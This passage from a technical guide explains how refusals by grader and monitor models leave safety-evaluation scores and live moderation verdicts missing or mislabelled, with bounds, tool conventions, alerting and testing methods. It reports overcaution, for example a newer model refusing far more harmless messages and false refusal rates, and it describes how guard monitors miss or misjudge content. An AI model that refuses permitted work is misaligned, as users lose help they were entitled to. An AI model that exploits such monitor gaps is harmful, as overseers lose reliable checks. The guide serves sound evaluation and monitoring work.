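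Menezes and colleagues, who tested Brazilian Portuguese models, did not notice for some time that grades were missing. In every earlier report of their project, their grader had refused to grade two of the six safety questions, and they corrected eight reports. All the models lost the same two questions, so comparisons between them at least used the same material, but the safety score no longer covered the questions most likely to trigger a refusal. The researchers also reviewed earlier work on unreliable graders, which covers problems such as a preference for long answers, and found no description of refusals removing questions from a score.

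Missing grades can follow a pattern even without refusals. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested graders on an AI dental hygiene coach, and each grader should have returned 8,400 scores. The missing scores clustered in particular graders and measures and, for one grader, in longer prompts. The paper therefore limits its conclusions to the responses that every grader could score. The researchers reran the missing items on the graders they hosted themselves and got the same unusable output, because they had set those models to answer as consistently as possible.

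### Reporting a range and grading the rest by hand

The researcher should report the whole range along with the number of refusals. If the grader finds h harmful answers and refuses r out of n, then

h / n ≤ harmful rate ≤ (h + r) / n

The width of the range is r / n, here eight percentage points. It assumes that the grader's other labels are correct.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a study of how models reason about preferences, reports accuracy with missing answers excluded, counted as wrong, and counted as right. One model ran out of tokens on 92 of 4,320 tasks. Its accuracy was 85.4% on the tasks it completed, 83.5% with the missing answers counted as wrong, and 85.7% with them counted as right. Over the study's full set of 8,640 tasks, the gap between counting missing answers as wrong and counting them as right was 2.1 points for single tasks. It was 3.3 points for a measure based on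 pairs, because one missing answer can leave a whole pair undecided. Missing answers would widen the gap in the same way for a safety test that counts a model as consistent only if it handles two versions of a request correctly.

Next, people should grade the missing items. At two minutes each, 80 answers take less than three hours. If that is too many, people can grade a random sample. Suppose they read 40 of the 80 and find 30 harmful. The estimated harmful rate for the whole test is then 10.6%, and reading only half of the 80 answers gives that estimate a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Some material needs an expert, since a reader without training in biology may not recognise a dangerous laboratory method.

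Inspect, the open-source evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a function for such corrections called `edit_score`. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, it stores the new grade with its author and the reason for the change, keeps the original value, and recalculates the overall result. Readers can then see which grades came from people.

Where hand grading is impossible, a second model's grades may narrow the range. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) presents a method for narrowing such ranges with imperfect measurements from language models. In an experiment with partly simulated customer-service data, the method made the ranges about 89% narrower on average. Such methods normally assume that, among items with the same true label, the extra measurement is unrelated to which labels are missing. That assumption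 may fail for safety grades, because the explicit wording that made the first model refuse could also affect the second model's grades.

### How evaluation tools count refusals

Published tests follow different conventions. The table draws on two UK AISI pages about Inspect (*Fallbacks* and *Scoring Policy*); DataRobot's *safety_refusal*, a benchmark for AI agents; *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026), an audit of whether models obey the safety rules they state; and a safety score from the cloud company Ubicloud.

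| Event | How the test counts it | What the convention suits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect: the tested model refuses | As ordinary output, which typically scores zero | Measuring what a deployed model does for its users |
| Inspect: the grader gives no readable grade | As unscored, outside the average but in a separate count | Graded tests whose readers check that count |
| DataRobot: a filter blocks the judge | As inconclusive | Testing an agent without blaming it for the judge's failure |
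| Mittal: Azure's filter blocks the prompt | As a refusal by the tested model, with a flag | Measuring a model and its filter together, as a user meets them |
| Ubicloud: a provider blocks the prompt | Outside the average, in a separate count | Rating a model that customers may run without that filter |

Inspect scores a refusal as zero, which can understate what a model can do in a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. It scores 30%, but it solved half of the tasks it attempted, and an attacker who got around the refusals might get it to solve up to 70%. UK AISI acknowledges that a zero from a refusal can't be distinguished from a real failure.

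Inspect's `fail_on_refusal` option raises an error when a model refuses, naming the model, its role in the test and the refusal category. By default, the first such error stops the whole evaluation, but a researcher can set Inspect to continue after errors. Researchers can also set the option separately for the tested model and the grader. UK AISI's example raises errors only for the tested model's refusals. A researcher testing whether a chat model refuses harmful requests might want the reverse, because the test is meant to count that model's refusals, while a refusal by the grader leaves a response ungraded.

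Raising an error when the grader refuses is risky if Inspect also retries failed items, because a retry can rerun the whole item, including the tested model's answer. If the grader refuses to grade 80 harmful answers and the tested model answers harmlessly on half of the second attempts, 40 of the cases could enter the results as harmless. The grader's default setting avoids this because Inspect marks an unreadable grade as unscored without rerunning anything, and the original answer remains available for hand grading.

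In the 1,000-answer example, Inspect would then report a harmful rate of 5.0%, with 920 scored items and 80 unscored ones. Those figures are enough to calculate the range, but the unscored count can be too low when a researcher runs each item several times, because Inspect by default averages only the runs that have grades. If the grader labels one run of an item and refuses another, Inspect counts the item as scored, and the refusal appears only in the records of individual runs.

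A grading panel's voting rule can also hide or reveal refusals. UK AISI's *Model Grading* requires more than half of the full panel to agree. If one of three graders refuses, the other two must agree or the item is unscored. A rule that counted only the votes cast would let a single grader decide when the other two refused.

Some benchmarks leave out unusable grades. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 5. UK AISI's Inspect version of *StrongREJECT* skips grades with missing fields. If 80 of 1,000 answers deserved a 5 but got no usable grade, and the other 920 averaged 0.5, the benchmark would report 0.5 instead of the true average of 0.86.

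DataRobot marks a case "inconclusive" after a filter block. This is fairer to the agent than a 0, because DataRobot's judge gives 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, so a 0 would mean that the agent had complied with a harmful request. However, the filter blocks some of the most adversarial prompts, so an agent could have a high score and many inconclusive cases while its behaviour on those prompts remains unknown.

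Mittal's convention of counting a provider's block as a refusal by the model fits the purpose of the audit less well. In one example, Azure blocked the question "How do I hunt down a human?" before o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, could answer it. The user would have got no answer, but the audit tests whether the model follows its own stated rules, and the block provides no evidence of that. If o4-mini's stated rules required it to always refuse such requests, counting the block as a refusal would make the model look more consistent than the evidence supports. Mittal marks each block with `provider_filter_blocked`, so another researcher could recalculate the results without them.

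Missing grades matter most when a team uses a test to decide whether to release a product. A testing tool from Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, leaves failed graders out of an item's average but marks the item with an error. Marked items don't count in the release decision, so a product cannot pass based only on simple automatic checks when every model grader is unreachable. A stricter team could also require the upper end of the range to meet its limit. With a limit of 6%, the chat model in the example would pass at 5.0% but fail at 12.6%.

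### Counting verdicts against requests

The marketplace can run a similar check during live monitoring by comparing the number of messages it received each day with the number of verdicts it stored. If it received 100,000 messages and stored 98,900 verdicts, its log should contain entries for the other 1,100, for example 1,080 refusals and 20 timeouts. If the log contains only the timeouts, 1,080 messages are unaccounted for.

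The message count should come from the delivery system, because the monitoring program's own count omits any message that never reaches it. Comparing the delivery system's count with the number of actual scans would have exposed the LiteLLM flaw described earlier, in which two safety checks finished without scanning ordinary web requests.

If a coding error has stored refusals as "safe" or as a risk of 0, the two totals can match even when verdicts are missing. The marketplace should therefore keep the provider's original response with each verdict and regularly check a sample to confirm that each response contains the label in the database.

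Ordinary error monitoring misses refusals by Anthropic's models, so Anthropic advises customers to track refusals separately and watch how often they occur, since their frequency may reveal a problem with the customer's prompts. Inspect shows a running count of refusals during every evaluation, and its `--log-refusals` option adds a warning for each one.

A count of zero refusals may mean that the software failed to report them. UK AISI's *Changelog* lists a correction on 15 October 2026 that made Inspect report refusals from Grok models and Meta's Muse models when it reaches them through a LiteLLM proxy. Before then, a researcher using that connection could have seen no refusals even when the models had refused. Any count that relies on the provider's refusal code is also likely to miss written refusals.

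A monitor can return a verdict on every item and still get some wrong. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that some guard models mistake refusal wording in the text under review for a sign of safety.

### Tracking refusals and setting alerts

An overall refusal rate can hide a large change in a small group. Suppose the marketplace normally has 1,080 refusals each day and receives 500 messages in Polish each day. If the refusal rate for Polish messages rises from 1% to 10%, total refusals increase by only 45, to 1,125. If messages were independent, the daily total would often vary by 30 or more by chance, so the operator would probably miss the increase. In a separate count for Polish, a rise from 5 to 50 would be obvious.

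The marketplace should therefore record at least the refusal category, the language and the model version for each refusal. The category helps locate the cause. A jump in `reasoning_extraction` refusals just after a developer edits the monitor's prompt probably comes from the edit, while a jump in `general_harms` refusals could come from a wave of threats or a stricter filter.

Fallback models make refusals harder to detect, because a message that gets a verdict from the second model may no longer look like a refusal. The marketplace should count the first model's refusals as well as the final ones. For each test item, Inspect records how many requests a fallback model answered. UK AISI states that Anthropic's interface does not report a refusal's category once a fallback has answered, but Anthropic's example of a fallback response includes it. An operator who needs the category should check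 a real response.

An operator can start by setting statistical limits for an alert. If refusals are independent and average 1,080 a day, the standard deviation is about 33, so a daily total below 980 or above 1,180 would be rare. But scams come in waves and traffic changes at weekends, so limits based on several past weeks will cause fewer false alarms.

A sudden fall in refusals should also trigger an alert. A drop to nearly zero may be good news, but it can also mean that the provider has changed its response format and the program no longer recognizes refusals. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a developer at LG Electronics reported that Azure had stopped blocking two Korean requests for news, one about technology and one about Yemen. Azure had rated them "high" for violence and now rated them "low", although the developer had not changed the filter's configuration. The lower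 rating seems more accurate for ordinary questions, but the developer could not tell whether the filter had improved or become too lenient. In its published reply, Microsoft recommended filter settings that blocked sensitive prompts and did not explain why the ratings had changed.

Operators can use these records for planning as well as for alarms. Bianco, the Talos author who recommends tracking refusal rates, wants organisations to use the data to plan for what he calls operational sovereignty, meaning that they have the final say over what their AI may do. If nearly all the refusals a security team receives concern malware, for example, the team could apply for verified access or move only that work to an open-weight model.

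### Simulating refusals

An operator should not have to wait for a real refusal to find out whether the alerts work. *llmposter*, a program that imitates the interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini, can return a refusal in each provider's own format. *llmposter 0.4.6* includes tests of this feature. The marketplace could connect its software to such a program and send it a harmless message about postage. The test should confirm four things:

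- The database records "no verdict" and the cause, with no "safe" label or risk score.
- The software applies the marketplace's rule for refused messages.
- The refusal count rises by one.
- Enough simulated refusals in a row trigger the alert.

Simulated refusals require no harmful text, so developers can run these tests after every code change without adding suspicious requests to the company's account. The tests should cover both a refusal in ordinary prose and one that comes partway through an answer. To test grading, a researcher can make the simulated grader refuse 80 of 1,000 items and check that the final report shows all 80 refusals.

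A simulation copies only the formats its developers knew about, so operators still need to test the real service occasionally to find any new ones the provider has introduced. In 2025, Anthropic offered a test string that triggered a refusal for this purpose, but its current instructions no longer mention it. Operators can instead send a few messages that the monitor has refused before through the complete system, which works as long as the model keeps refusing them.

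### Rechecking after a provider changes its model or filters

The marketplace should also keep a fixed set of human-labelled messages, both harmful and harmless, in its main languages. Before it moves to a new model, it can send the set to the old and new versions and compare which messages each refuses. A newer version can refuse far more than its predecessor, as Claude Opus 5.5 did.

The set must be fairly large to detect rare refusals. If a model refuses none of 300 harmless messages, its false refusal rate could still be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 messages with no refusals. On the marketplace, the difference between those rates is nearly 900 wrongly refused messages a day.

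Providers can change a filter without changing the model's name, so the marketplace should repeat the test regularly, perhaps weekly, and whenever an alert suggests a change. It should also record the date of each run. Because the test messages stay the same, the dated results help distinguish a new filter from a change in what people write.

Researchers who compare safety scores over time need to recheck their grader in the same way. If it has changed, they should also have the new version grade a sample of the old answers. Otherwise, the harmful rate could appear to fall only because the new grader refuses more often.
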